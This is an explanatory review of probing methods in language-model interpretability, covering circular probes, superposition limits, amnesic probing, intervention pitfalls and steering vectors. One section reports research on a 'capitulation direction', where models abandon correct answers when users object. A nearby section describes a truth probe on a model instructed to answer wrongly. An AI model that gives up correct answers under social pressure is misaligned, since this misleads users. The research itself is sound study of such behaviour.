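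If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each has two coordinates.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto Monday's direction | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Projection onto the perpendicular direction | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The projection onto Monday's direction picks out Monday with a threshold of 0.8, but it gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. Tilting the direction slightly towards Tuesday gives all seven days different scores, but ranks them Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. A line in the plane can only split the circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can detect "Saturday or Sunday" but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday".

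The two projections together identify every day of the week, so Engels and colleagues fit a circular probe, which consists of two linear probes trained to output the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle. They consider the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, though one direction can't capture it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extends the approach to other shapes by fitting a linear map from the activation to a whole subspace.

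Engels and colleagues moved activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to another point on the circle and set the rest of each activation to its average. The models' answers to questions such as "two days from Monday" changed to match the new point. In early layers, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation.

A circular probe can also miss a concept that the model represents in a different shape. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Their circular probes found the month named in the question at that month's own token, but they couldn't reliably find the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Yet by swapping parts of activations between prompts, the team showed that the last token carries the answer from layer 18. At that layer, the model represents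 the answer as the number 14, the sum of six and August's place in the year, and converts it to February only later. When the team copied the part of the activation that carries this number into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

The gaps between days on the circle may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign of continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found similar-sized shifts for phrases such as "very rainy". They then had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves on a given day. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it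 the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest two ways a text about Monday could get a low "Monday" score. When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the activation usually stayed on one day's spoke but moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. In web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together, so that activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 radii from their average, which is more than the 0.38 between Monday and Tuesday in the table. A projection onto the circle alone can't correct for this shift, but a probe fitted to the full activation may cancel some of it with weights outside the plane.

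### Stored linearly but not linearly readable

Superposition can prevent a linear probe from finding a concept even when every concept has its own direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often conflate. Linear representation is the sum of feature directions described in the first section. Linear accessibility means that linear probes can recover each feature's strength from that sum. Shi and colleagues call it non-linear superposition when some decoder can recover a feature but no linear decoder can.

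The three directions from the first section, spaced 120 degrees apart, are enough to show the difference. Suppose feature 1 points along the first axis, and a probe has to detect whether the feature's strength is above 0.5.

| Text | Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Activation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 1, 0 | (0.1, 0.87) | Positive |
| B | 0.6, 0, 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | Positive |
| C | 0.1, 0, 0 | (0.1, 0) | Negative |

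C lies exactly halfway between A and B, so any linear score for C is the average of the scores for A and B. If A and B are both above the threshold, C is too.

A nonlinear method can recover the strengths by assuming that few features are active at once. Many combinations of strengths produce text A's activation, because raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. Among the combinations without negative strengths, the one with the smallest total is (0.6, 1, 0), which is correct. Mathematicians who study compressed sensing have established when this method works. If at most k of m features are active, about k log(m/k) dimensions can be enough to recover all the strengths exactly.

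Garg and colleagues proved that when k of m features are active, linear probes need many more dimensions than nonlinear decoders. They need at least on the order of k² log(m/k)/log k dimensions, and on the order of k² log m is enough. In the worst case, the other active features all push a probe's score in the same direction, so each may contribute only about 1/k of the tolerated error. Keeping the overlap between features that small requires a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k². Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe hardly reduces that number.

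*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a million concepts with 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. These estimates ignore constant factors. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the formula's value, which here would be about 1,840 dimensions.

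The quadratic requirement also assumes that probes must work for every possible combination of active features, including very unlucky ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that if the feature directions are random, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough for linear probes to succeed on a given combination with high probability. In the previous section's interference calculation, with 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, a single probe had a false alarm rate of about 0.07%. That rate may be acceptable for monitoring one concept, but reading all million concepts this way would produce about 700 false detections in each text along with the 100 real ones.

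### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested linear probes on artificial activations in which they knew every concept's direction and strength. They withheld certain combinations of concepts from training. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data paired concept 1 with concept 3. The probes had to predict whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5.

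They compared the probes with two methods that first recover the strengths and then fit a linear classifier to them. A sparse autoencoder estimates the strengths in one step, using an encoder learned from the training data. Per-sample sparse coding searches anew for each activation to find a few dictionary directions whose sum comes close to it.

Given the true directions, sparse coding predicted the label with about 97% accuracy on new combinations, for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. When it learned the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but was less accurate than the probe with many more. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

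The probe's errors may come from a shortcut as well as from overlap between directions. If concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in training, a probe can use concept 2 to predict concept 1, as in the earlier examples of nuisance attributes. Sparse coding with the true directions succeeded, so the activations contained enough information for the task, but the test doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

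Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain the failure of sparse autoencoders differently in two versions of their paper. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, they attribute it to the one-step encoder and report that replacing the encoder with a per-sample search substantially improves results, even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. In the updated full text, they report that this replacement does not meaningfully help, because many of the dictionary's directions are wrong. On either account, sparse coding needs a good dictionary, and the simulations show that one is hard to learn when there are thousands of concepts.

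Sparse coding had only a small advantage over linear probes on a real language model. Across eight text-classification datasets, classifiers for Gemma 2 2B averaged 95.8% with sparse coding, 95.6% with linear probes and 94.6% with a sparse autoencoder. These tests did not withhold any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public benchmark that does so for natural-language concepts, so the failure on new combinations was shown only on simulated data.

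### Do transformers have to keep concepts linear?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* argues that linear probes work because of how transformers are designed. Attention modules and the final step that produces the logits both read the residual stream through fixed matrices. Because these matrices are the same for every text, a linear reader that detects France must get the same projection from "France" as from "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The paper concludes that any feature the model communicates through such a reader must lie in a linear subspace that doesn't depend on the context. A feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so the two-dimensional weekday circle is within this limit.

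The theorem assumes much of its conclusion, because it applies only to "communicable" features, which by definition a linear reader can recover. It therefore doesn't rule out concepts that the network holds in another form. The paper also acknowledges that its argument may not cover how attention selects the positions it reads from, which depends on products of activations. Multilayer perceptrons are nonlinear readers too. Each neuron begins with a weighted sum, but several neurons together can respond to an exclusive-or.

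In an experiment from the same paper, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 with a multilayer perceptron in place of the usual linear output step. In some training runs, this output network was right about 95% of the time on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. The nonlinear output network therefore allowed the model to represent answers in a linearly readable form but did not require it. In an ordinary language model, the argument for linearity is strongest near the output, because activations in the middle of the network still have many nonlinear layers ahead of them.

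A linear probe may also miss a concept because it is applied one step too early. Transformers usually rescale an activation before a component uses it, in a step called layer normalisation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a toy model, no linear boundary separates true from false statements before normalisation, but one can exist afterwards. Suppose one entry is always 1, and activations have length 2 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Dividing each activation by its length turns the constant entry into 0.5 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, which a linear probe can tell apart.

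### What a nonlinear probe adds

A neural network probe with two hidden neurons can compute the exclusive-or. One neuron computes max(0, h₁ + h₂) and the other max(0, −h₁ − h₂), and their sum is 2 for the positive examples and 0 for the negative ones. A multilayer perceptron in the model's next layer could do the same calculation. But the probe's success doesn't show that the model ever does it, because if the activation contains only h₁ and h₂, the probe itself computed the exclusive-or.

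Researchers disagree about whether probes should be linear. According to *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), some prefer linear probes because they memorise less, while others point out that some linguistic features may not be linearly separable. The study uses a probe with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons as a compromise.

For simple properties of words, a nonlinear probe's extra capacity often isn't useful. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed language models for each word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as tense or number. It compared the probes by selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's measure based on control tasks. Nonlinear probes were mostly no more selective than linear ones, and often less so, in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian. But in Turkish they were more selective for several families of models, especially for dictionary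 forms.

When a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, the next step is to look for a simpler description of what the nonlinear probe reads. In the Othello network, nonlinear probes correctly showed that the activations determined each piece's colour. Relabelling the pieces then revealed a linear code for a different concept, which the nonlinear probes had been able to convert into colour. For the weekdays, adding a second linear direction provides the simpler description. If researchers find no such description, they still need to compare the nonlinear probe's results with those from an untrained copy of the model, as they would for a linear probe.

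## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model's activations can contain information that never affects its output. *Refit the Probe* illustrates this with an activation that stores a concept's value y twice, h = (y, y). A probe that reads the first entry classifies every text correctly. If the later layers read only the second entry, the model uses the concept but not the entry that the probe reads. If they read neither entry, the model doesn't use the concept. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, so telling them apart requires intervening on the activation.

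### Removing, exchanging and adding

Most interventions work along a direction v of length 1, usually a probe's weight vector divided by its length. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and a text has the activation h = (1, 2), so its projection onto v is 2.2. A second text, the source, has the activation (3, 4) and a projection of 5.

| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
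| Remove the direction | h − (v·h)v | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 |
| Exchange the coordinate | h + (v·h_source − v·h)v | (2.68, 4.24) | 5 |
| Steer with strength 2 | h + 2v | (2.2, 3.6) | 4.2 |

Removal tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the information. Barez and colleagues explain that exchange tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Steering tests much the same thing without a source text. Researchers can also learn v by adjusting it until exchanging its coordinate changes the output as they want.

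### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words by removing them from the last activation before the prediction.

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
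4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations.
5. Compare its accuracy with the accuracy after removing equally many random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
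| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries accurately, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT no longer uses the information by the last layer. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six points are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation.

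Repeated removal can also destroy a lot of other information. For grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 of the 768 directions in the space. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They then tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE removes equally few directions and is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

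When the original method removed information about 45 detailed parts of speech, BERT's word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 14.6%. It fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a percentage point. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

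### Why removing one direction proves little

Many studies remove only the probe's own direction. In the example h = (y, y), this deletes the first entry, which the probe reads, but a new probe can still read y from the second. The model fails if its later layers read the first entry, even though y is still present. If they read the second entry, the output doesn't change, even though the model depends on y.

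*Refit the Probe* reports that, in small networks trained on formal tasks, a probe refitted after one direction was removed recovered its original accuracy in every case checked. The removal still lowered a transformer's accuracy by about a third on a task that requires counting open brackets. On two other tasks, including the odd-or-even task, it lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would suggest that they hardly used the information.

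Removing up to 100 directions, each chosen by refitting the probe, reversed that conclusion. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. In one training run, however, a network still solved the odd-or-even task when linear probes could no longer recover the answer from that layer. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form.

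### When an exchange works for the wrong reason

Removing a projection can produce activations that never occur naturally. Replacing it with the projection from another text uses a value that does occur, but the combination with the rest of the activation can still be unnatural. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that such a replacement can activate a normally dormant pathway.

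Suppose the first entry of an activation follows the concept, but the output depends only on the second entry, which is 0 in every text. The base text has the activation (−1, 0) and the source text has (1, 0). Replacing the base's coordinate along v = (0.71, 0.71) with the source's adds (1, 1) to the base activation and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second entry is now 1. This makes v seem to be a direction through which the concept affects the output, even though the output doesn't depend on the first entry and the second entry was the same in both texts.

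Copying the whole activation from the source text reveals the mistake, because it leaves the second entry at 0 and the output unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends this comparison for every learned direction and proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the example, v raises the output by 1 and the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71) lowers it by 1.

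This happens often with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It starts from random directions, swaps the activations' coordinates along them between many pairs of texts, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the outputs closer to those expected from the source texts. It doesn't try to predict the concept from the activation. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, on film reviews with Qwen2.5 0.5B, swapping the coordinate along a single learned direction moved the final output three times as far as replacing the whole activation.

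The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess effect disappeared. So a learned direction with an unusually large effect is not necessarily a purer representation of the concept.

### How a probe ends up on unused directions

The method used to fit a probe can determine whether its direction affects the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compared probes fitted by ordinary least squares with probes fitted by ridge regression, which adds the penalty λ‖w‖².

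They analysed the weights along the principal directions of the activations. These are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so each weight can be calculated separately. Let z_j be the coordinate of example j along one such direction and f_j the value of the target, both with their averages subtracted. The best weight w minimises

sum of (w·z_j − f_j)² over all n examples + λw².

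Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j. Dividing by n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

Without a penalty, a direction with very little variance can get an enormous weight.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with the target | Weight without a penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
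| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.010 |

The unpenalised probe points almost entirely along the quiet direction, which accounts for 99.99% of its squared length. The penalty cuts the probe's weight on that direction a thousandfold and barely changes its weight on the other direction.

The quiet direction's covariance may be due to chance. With n examples, chance typically produces a covariance of about σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. If σ_v is 0.01, σ_f is 1 and there are 100 examples, this is 0.001, the value in the table. The covariance can also be real and recur in new data, even though no later layer uses the direction.

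As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the features' covariances with the target, so the probe acts less like a filter and more like a pattern. A high-variance direction that is unrelated to the target still gets no weight.

### Birth years in Llama 2

Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on Llama 2 7B with 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The probes predicted each person's birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. The prompt continued with "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. The team averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, to get an expected decade.

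They then swapped the coordinate along a direction between two people. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its expected decade should move to the source person's. The intervention loss is the average squared distance from that decade, so lower is better. For comparison, they also used distributed alignment search to learn a direction that minimizes the same squared distance. Under this objective, a larger effect no longer helps once the prediction reaches the right decade.

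| Direction | Probe error on all data | Probe error on held-out data | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 0.38 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.28 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Learned from interventions | 0.69 | Not reported | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probe fitted the data best, but exchanging its coordinate gave a loss of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. On this test, the ridge probe did almost as well as the direction trained on intervention outcomes. That direction was a poor probe, with an error of 0.69 on a target whose variance is 1, so it explained only 31% of the variance in birth year.

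A held-out test would have revealed the problem here, because the least-squares probe did worse than the ridge probe on new people. It would not have helped in the team's other experiment, which used a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Predicting the next symbol requires tracking how probable each state is, and the probes read these probabilities. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe had an error of 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for the ridge probe. Yet steering with the least-squares probe had almost no effect, with an intervention loss of 0.21, compared with 0.002 for the ridge probe.

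Both tests make tiny changes along a low-variance direction, so they can affect the output only if later layers amplify that direction as strongly as the probe does. To check whether some combination of low-variance directions might still affect Llama's output, the team ran distributed alignment search within the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights. They found no combination that changed the output much.

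The evidence for ridge regression is weaker than the evidence against least squares. Emneby and colleagues used the intervention loss to choose λ on the same data they used to report their results, and too large a penalty made the Llama loss worse again. Even the best direction left a typical error of 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention. The theory also covers only least-squares probes for continuous targets, while most probes use logistic regression.

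### Predicting when a model gives in

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts capitulation, meaning that a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions and replied to the answers with objections such as "Are you certain about that?" For questions on which a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes kept the correct one, they took the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes.

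They tested each direction on questions not used to compute it and compared its AUROC with a threshold from shuffled labels. Seven of the eight directions passed. They then removed the direction at every layer in three of these models and counted how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Answers switched before removal | Change after removal (percentage points) | 95% interval |
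|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Two directions that predicted capitulation significantly better than chance had no detectable effect when removed. Removing the third cut the switches by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction predicts, rather than whether it is statistically significant, indicates whether the model uses it.

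Three models are too few to establish that rule. The interval for the smallest model includes a drop larger than the one in Qwen2.5 7B, so only the Llama result rules out an effect of that size. Neither null result shows that the model doesn't use the information, because removing one direction can leave other copies of it in place. The directions may also partly reflect the user's wording, since the compared conversations always differed in the kind of objection the user made, such as simple doubt or an emotional appeal.

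### Which parts of a probe's direction matter?

A probe's direction can affect the output through only some of its components. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder once by the dot product of each feature's direction with the probe's weights, and once by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

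Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and influence on the output changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This comparison favours the first group, because the team chose those features partly for their influence on the output. Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's score most.

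Another selection method avoids that advantage by picking features according to how much they contributed to the probe's score on actual texts. Removing 16 of these features changed 17.6% of the answers. Much of the mismatch therefore came from selecting features by their weights alone, since a feature can rank highly by weight even if it is rarely active.

Gradients can also show how the relation between presence and use changes during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the gradient of the model's prediction error that lay in the directions a probe reads. They compared it with the share in random directions and corrected for memorised words. In Pythia 1B, the measure for part of speech peaked early and then fell, while probe accuracy rose and levelled off. A gradient describes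 only the effect of very small changes, so it can suggest which directions to intervene on but can't replace the intervention.

### Steering vectors that differ but act alike

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one direction reliably switched the language in which several models wrote. But removing the direction didn't completely erase the choice of language, so the models evidently represent it in other ways too.

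Steering also can't establish that a direction is the model's representation of a concept, because other directions may have the same effect. Suppose an activation (h₁, h₂) affects the output only through 2h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 0), (0, 2) or (2, −2) each raises this sum by 2, although the last two vectors have a cosine of −0.71. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives the general argument. A small steering vector v shifts the output by Jv, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of every logit to every activation entry. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

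They tested five traits, including formality and politeness, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they compared a difference of means with the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet automatic classifiers gave the resulting texts similar trait scores, differing by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much.

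In another test, they added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. The trait scores again changed little, but the logits shifted 54% to 105% as much as under the original steering vector. The added vector therefore changed the output considerably, in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure. The experiment supports the conclusion that a trait score can't single out one direction, but not the stronger claim that the directions have identical effects.

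Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, for example with or without instructions and worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. No kind was clearly better on average, but the vectors' effects on individual questions often differed, and some were negatively correlated.

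Steering made the desired answer less probable for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples lay further apart along the steering direction. Higher decodability along that direction therefore went with better control, but we can't tell from this correlation whether the model normally uses the direction.

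### Does a probe have to read what the model uses?

Someone who uses a probe only to classify texts can argue that it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Whether a message asks for help with a cyberattack is a fact about the message, and a probe can detect it from information that the model doesn't use. On this view, the probe needs to pass the tests for accuracy and for nuisance attributes, but not an intervention test.

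Results from the small transformer support the reply. The least-squares probe is the better choice for someone who only wants to know the hidden-state probabilities, because its error on held-out sequences was about a tenth of the ridge probe's. For birth years, however, the ridge probe was better both at prediction and under intervention, so the same probe suited both aims.

A probe that relies on quiet directions may also be fragile. In the worked example, where the quiet direction has a weight of 10, a shift of 0.1 along it changes the score by 1, while the same shift along the loud direction changes the score by 0.01. A new kind of text or further training of the model could cause such a shift. A held-out test won't reveal this weakness if its texts come from the same source as the training data.

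The reply doesn't cover claims about the model itself, such as that it believes a statement or that a certain direction makes it give in to users. An operator could still use the Llama 3.1 8B direction as a weak warning of capitulation, even though removing that direction changed nothing. The warning works only as long as the correlation holds. If further training made the model more resistant to objections without changing its activations along that direction, the score would keep predicting capitulation as before.
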